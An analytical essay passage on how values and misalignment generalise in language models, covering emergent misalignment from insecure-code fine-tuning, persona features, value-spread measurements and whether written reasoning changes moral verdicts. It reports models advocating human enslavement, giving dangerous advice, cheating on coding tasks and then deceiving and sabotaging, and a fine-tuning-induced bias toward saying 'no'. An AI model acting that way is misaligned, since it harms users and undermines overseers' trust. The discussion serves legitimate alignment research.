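In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported something very similar in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous suggestions to a user who complained of being bored. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

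That figure doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, and most of its answers were acceptable even on those eight questions. The effect also varied between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for programming. Even so, the result is surprising by human standards, since nobody would expect a programmer to start recommending the enslavement of humanity after a month of writing sloppy code.

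However, the trait that spread was a willingness to do harm. Kahneman and Klein's argument is about skill at noticing signs that other people miss. Training on the code gave the model no practice at this, and the questions afterwards didn't test it. Narrow training in malice could therefore make a model more malicious everywhere, and the model might still need separate practice to notice a guest's hand over her glass and a recovery meeting in a user's calendar. Emergent misalignment is evidence against the prediction for what a model is inclined to do, but it doesn't show whether the prediction holds for what a model notices.

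### Which values spread to which

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues have since measured this kind of spread for desirable values in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). They extracted 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as being honest and considerate towards third parties, and found enough training data for 49 of them. For each of the 49, they trained separate copies of four open models, once on 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer followed the value better, and once on demonstrations. They then tested every copy on all 66 values.

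The tests were 11,188 short scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Another language model judged how well each response followed a given value, and the average over all the scenarios involving that value gave a score between 0 and 1. Call the score before training a and the score after training a′. If the score rises, the spread is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

and if it falls, the spread is

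(a′ − a) / a

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on admitting uncertainty, and 0.7 after training on respect for privacy. The score rose by 0.1 out of a possible 0.4, so the spread is 0.25. If it had dropped to 0.45, it would have lost 0.15 of its 0.6, and the spread would be −0.25. A spread of 1 means the model now always follows the value it wasn't trained on, and −1 means it never does. The formula makes values comparable when they start at different levels, but it also magnifies small rises near the top. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97 counts as 0.4, although it might be little more than noise in the judging.

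Liu and colleagues wanted to predict the spread before any training. They used a text-comparison program to score how similar the written descriptions of each pair of values were. Similarity was almost useless for predicting whether training on one value would strengthen the other. The ranking of pairs by similarity had a correlation of only 0.05 with their ranking by spread, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

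They did better by looking inside the models. They had each model process answers that followed a value and answers that opposed it, and took the difference in its internal activity. Values with similar differences tended to spread to each other, and the best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45. No method based on similarity could have scored much above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on privacy may affect candour more than the reverse.

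A correlation of 0.45 still leaves most of the ordering unexplained, since its square is about 0.2. Some of the improvement also didn't depend on looking inside the models. Predictions improved substantially when Liu and colleagues used the same text-comparison program on examples of conduct instead of descriptions. This fits Churchland's view that a person's grasp of a value lies more in cases than in the sentence that names it. But using a program to compare short descriptions is a crude method, and someone who thought about what each value requires of an assistant might well have beaten 0.05.

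Liu and colleagues also used the internal measure to study how well models hold to their values under pressure. They trained one of the models on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated the values into the conversation, as though the model had already given it, and checked whether the model returned to its values or kept violating them. Models held to their values better when the six had similar internal patterns (correlation 0.43), which suggests that such values reinforce one another. Similarity between the values' descriptions made no clear difference (0.12).

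### A whole character from a few acts

Training a model on code can change what it says about human freedom. One explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would behave the way it is being trained to, and then plays that character. *Possibility of Virtue* points out that people make such inferences all the time. If a man gives up his seat to a pregnant woman, we take him to be considerate, and if he kicks a dog because he wants to hurt it, we take him to be cruel. A model that learns to predict what people write must learn to do this too, because a character who is cruel to animals is seldom kind to people later in the story.

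A made-up calculation shows how quickly the inference could work. Suppose a model starts out treating itself as 1,000 times more likely to be decent than malicious. Suppose also that a decent assistant hands over insecure code without warning 5% of the time, by mistake, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. Each example of this then multiplies the odds of malice by 10. After three examples, malice and decency are equally likely, and after six, malice is 1,000 times more likely. Training may push a model in the same direction, though it doesn't perform this calculation.

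If the user asks for insecure code to show a class what to avoid, decent and malicious assistants would both supply it, so the example is no evidence of malice. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code with requests like this and found no broad misalignment. This is probably the best evidence for the character explanation, because the act is the same and only its apparent motive has changed. Anthropic researchers found something similar in late 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more willing to deceive and sabotage in other situations. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, it still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct mostly disappeared.

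In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in misaligned models. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better, so the pattern influences behavior. It is less clear whether the pattern represents a character or just harmful language of the kind that villains use.

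Training a model on one good trait can also change its other traits. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which training on specific positive traits produced good behaviour across a range of tests, and another in which training models to be warmer made them flatter users and get more facts wrong. The second result makes sense if the model was learning to be a certain kind of person, since most people know someone warm who tells everyone what they want to hear. It also lends some support to Anthropic's worry that a rigid rule about recommending professional help could change how a model sees itself.

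If this explanation is right, models may generalise moral lessons more broadly than people do. The children Hartshorne and May studied were honest in one situation and dishonest in another, but people describe each other as simply honest or dishonest, and novelists write characters who stay consistent from scene to scene. A model trained on these descriptions may have learned to treat character as more consistent than it is in real people, and may have come to behave that consistently itself.

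*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation. It argues that training on insecure code weakens the model's earlier safety training, so bad behaviour that was always possible returns without the model learning a new character. This may account for part of the effect in chatbots, but Betley and colleagues also found misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained and so had little or no safety training to lose.

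Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the broad lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one. When they trained a model on bad medical advice, they could limit the harm to medicine only by penalising changes in its other answers. Without that penalty, training produced a general tendency to do harm, which fitted the data well and required a smaller change to the model. This may be why the character explanation works, rather than a rival to it. If pretraining has already given the model a compact way to represent a harmful character, a small adjustment can bring it out, whereas training has to build a character that is harmful about medicine and kind about everything else.

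Similarity to the training data also plays some part. Betley and colleagues' models misbehaved more often when they had to answer in a format that looked like code, which an exemplar model would predict but a change of character alone would not. Researchers could separate the explanations by adding many stories to pretraining about people who sabotage code but are otherwise honest and kind. Training on insecure code should then affect the model's other answers much less if the model is inferring a character, but the stories should make little difference if the code is wearing away safety training.

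## Does written-out reasoning correct a model's first answer?

The two-process view predicts that trained responses will sometimes be wrong in unfamiliar situations and that deliberation will correct them. This is awkward to test on people because they remember their first answer to a dilemma. Researchers can ask a language model for an immediate answer, then ask the same model again in a new conversation and have it write out its reasoning before answering. Written reasoning seems to change few verdicts in newer models, and it is often hard to tell whether the changes are improvements.

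### How far the comparison with deliberation goes

A model that has to answer yes or no at once can do very little reasoning first. If it writes 300 words before answering, it gets about 300 more rounds of calculation, and each round can use everything written so far. The model can list who would be harmed, refer back to the list and revise its judgment, much as a person does when making notes.

In Cushman's account, people have one process that stores the value of actions and another that predicts their results, so the second can catch the first one's mistakes. But a model's reasoning and its immediate answer come from the same trained network, so training that distorted one may have distorted the other. A shopping agent rewarded for promptly repeating past orders may also have learned to write convincing reasons for repeating them. Correction may still be possible, since a person's habits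 and deliberation also share one brain and influence each other.

A more serious problem is that the written steps may not have determined the answer. The network could strongly favour "no" before it writes a word, then produce a case for "no". Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, cite earlier evidence that models don't consistently base their answers on the reasoning they write. If Haidt is right, people often don't base their moral judgments on the reasons they give either.

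### Verdicts with and without reasoning

Greene connects deliberation with utilitarian judgements. One comparison of models seems to fit this well, but it can't show that reasoning made the answers more utilitarian, because the models also differ in other ways. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put the two trolley cases to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. GPT-4o, which answers directly, recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never recommended pushing the man. o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, recommended pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time. The prompts also only named the dilemmas ("You know the Trolley Problem"), which could lead a model to recall a famous answer.

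Samway and colleagues used the same models throughout and changed only whether they reasoned before deciding or decided first and then explained. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups varied in size and in their members' age, gender, social status and fitness. On a scale from 0 (always save the single person) to 1 (always save the larger group), the models averaged 0.64 when they decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first.

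Although the models' decisions fit Greene's theory, the reasons they gave don't. He would expect deliberation to bring out reasons about consequences, but about 53% of the reasons that models gave before deciding concerned outcomes, compared with about 62% of those they gave afterwards. This may be partly because Samway and colleagues counted treating all lives equally as a duty-based reason. Utilitarians believe in it too, and the models that gave this reason more often tended to save more people.

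Samway and colleagues suspect that when a model decides first, it relies on associations from training, such as one between being a doctor and being worth saving. It would then justify the choice by pointing to the good the doctor will do. They didn't test this explanation, which would be close to what Haidt says of people.

Newer models seem to change their verdicts less. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave each of five models 100 scenarios, three times with reasoning on and three times with it off. The majority verdict differed between the two modes on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably chance, since verdicts could differ between identical requests on as many as 7 of the 100 scenarios. Claude's low figure isn't very informative, because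 Claude wrote an average of only 33 tokens of reasoning, compared with 2,639 for Qwen.

Verdicts change more often on everyday conflicts, though reasoning may not be the cause. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models judged 100 unaltered posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Asking the models to explain themselves before giving a verdict, rather than after, changed 22.8% of the verdicts. But moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%, even though this gave the models nothing new to think about. Models built to reason at length weren't much steadier, and 19.4% of their verdicts changed when the prompt format changed.

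### A habit of doing nothing

Most of these dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily better, but researchers can still check whether a model contradicts itself.

One kind of contradiction comes from omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* (404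 Media) reports that this second bias was between 9.8 and 33.7 percentage points in the models and 4.6 in people.

The preference for "no" may come from the form of the question rather than from any shift in moral judgement, which is the explanation Huang (2026) gives in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' choices.

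Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the two biases. Dolan reports that a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both, while the pretrained-only version showed neither. This makes the preference for inaction look like a habit the model acquired in fine-tuning. On the two-process view, deliberation should correct that kind of response.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested whether written-out reasoning corrects a model's first answer. In one of their cases, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, your friend will put the deer down if you ask. In the second, your friend will do it unless you object. A consistent model would either ask in the first version and stay silent in the second, so that the deer is put down in both, or stay silent in the first and object in the second, so that it is put down in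 neither. If a model does nothing in both versions, the deer is put down only in the second, and the outcome depends on the starting situation.

Lee and colleagues gave 218 such pairs to eight models, most of them small or fairly old, and varied what the models had to do before giving a final answer.

| Before the final answer, the model | Did nothing in both versions | Intervened in both versions | Wanted the same outcome in both |
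|---|---|---|---|
| wrote nothing | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| reasoned step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| stated a general principle and applied it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| gave a tentative answer and argued against it | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| gave a tentative answer and imagined the situation reversed | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Step-by-step reasoning corrected some contradictory answers but replaced others with the opposite contradiction. It cut omission bias by 16 percentage points, but consistent answers rose by only 8 points. The other 8 points came from models that now intervened regardless of the situation.

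Lee and colleagues think that reasoning fails after a tentative answer because the model defends what it has already written. This resembles Haidt's view of moral reasoning, but it can't be the whole explanation. A model that only defended its first answers should show about the same omission bias as one that answers directly, which was 30%, but these models reached 40% and 57%. The instructions may have pushed them towards inaction. One set limited the argument to a single sentence, and the other was complicated enough that a small model might have confused the two versions of the case. Comparing each tentative answer with the final one would show how often the models defended their first answer.

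### Do the written reasons settle the answer?

Lee and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning in 517 cases where a model answering directly had chosen to do nothing in both versions. With step-by-step reasoning, 270 of these became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 switched to intervening in both versions. The models used the language of moral principle in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 62% of those that switched to intervening in both, so an appeal to principle is a poor sign that the reasoning has gone well.

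Samway and colleagues offer better evidence that reasoning can affect a model's decision. The kinds of reasons a model gave before deciding were a much better predictor of how often it saved the larger group than the kinds it gave afterwards. Because a model writes its words in order, only the reasons it gave first could have influenced the decision. But an early leaning towards one group could have shaped both the reasoning and the decision and produced the same result, and Samway and colleagues say they can't establish causation.

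The models Madur tested also named the ethical theory behind each verdict, choosing from six labels such as "utilitarian" and "deontological". Switching reasoning on changed the label on 9% to 19% of scenarios. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the justification more often than the verdict, which was true of every model tested. This resembles how people kept condemning Julie and Mark as they dropped one reason after another. However, the label also differed between identical requests on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, so much of the relabelling may be noise. The label also had more room to change, because the models chose from six labels but only two verdicts.

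Longer checking doesn't reliably make a model's verdicts more consistent either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for places where models re-examined their conclusions or considered another interpretation. When a model did this under all three prompt formats, its verdicts agreed across the formats 38% of the time, compared with 76% when it never did. The checking probably didn't cause the disagreement, because different models tended to re-check the same posts, presumably the harder ones. But the results do show that a model's verdict on a hard case often still varies with the prompt format after the model visibly re-checks it.

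Another approach is to grade the reasoning itself. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about 1,000 scenarios. About 39% of the criteria concern whether the model identifies the relevant considerations and assumptions. A model's scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well it reasoned about these scenarios.

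A high score on this test still wouldn't show that a model's reasoning determined its answer. The researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases, and the two sets received nearly identical average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. A fair test of argument should score both sides similarly, since many dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. But a model could therefore choose an answer first, argue well for it and score as highly as one that had deliberated.

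Researchers could test this more directly by stopping a model halfway through its reasoning, replacing its main argument with an equally good one for the other side, and letting it finish. If the final answer rarely changed, the argument probably had little effect on it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

None of these studies separates cases that resemble a model's training from cases that don't, so they don't show whether reasoning helps most where the two-process view predicts it will. Madur comes closest. Without reasoning, its five models all agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 out of 10 without reasoning to 6.7 with it.

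But disputed cases can be familiar. They include versions of the footbridge case, which philosophers have discussed for decades and which is almost certainly in the models' training data. Madur also selected the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed on them. Some of that disagreement must have been chance, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat on a second attempt even without reasoning. Chance could also explain why the models stopped agreeing on 4 of the other 79.

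A proper test would need situations that pretraining can't have covered. Researchers could invent a moral code for a fictional society, much as Baines and colleagues invented a charter for trading voyages, and train a model on demonstrations from only some parts of that society's life. They would then test it on new cases from those parts and from others, with and without reasoning. The code would have to settle each test case, so that the researchers could count correct answers. The extra benefit of reasoning on unfamiliar cases would be

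(U with reasoning − U without) − (F with reasoning − F without)

where U and F are the percentages of correct answers on unfamiliar and familiar cases. If reasoning raised U from 60 to 75 and F from 80 to 83, the result would be 12 points in favour of the two-process view. The familiar cases would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, because a model that already gets 99% of them right can't gain much from reasoning.

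The researchers should also have the model write an equal amount of irrelevant text before some of its answers. If that helped as much as reasoning did, the benefit would come from the extra computation and not from the arguments. Other cases could test whether reasoning helps a model find a decisive fact buried in a long record, such as the recovery meeting in the shopping agent's calendar.
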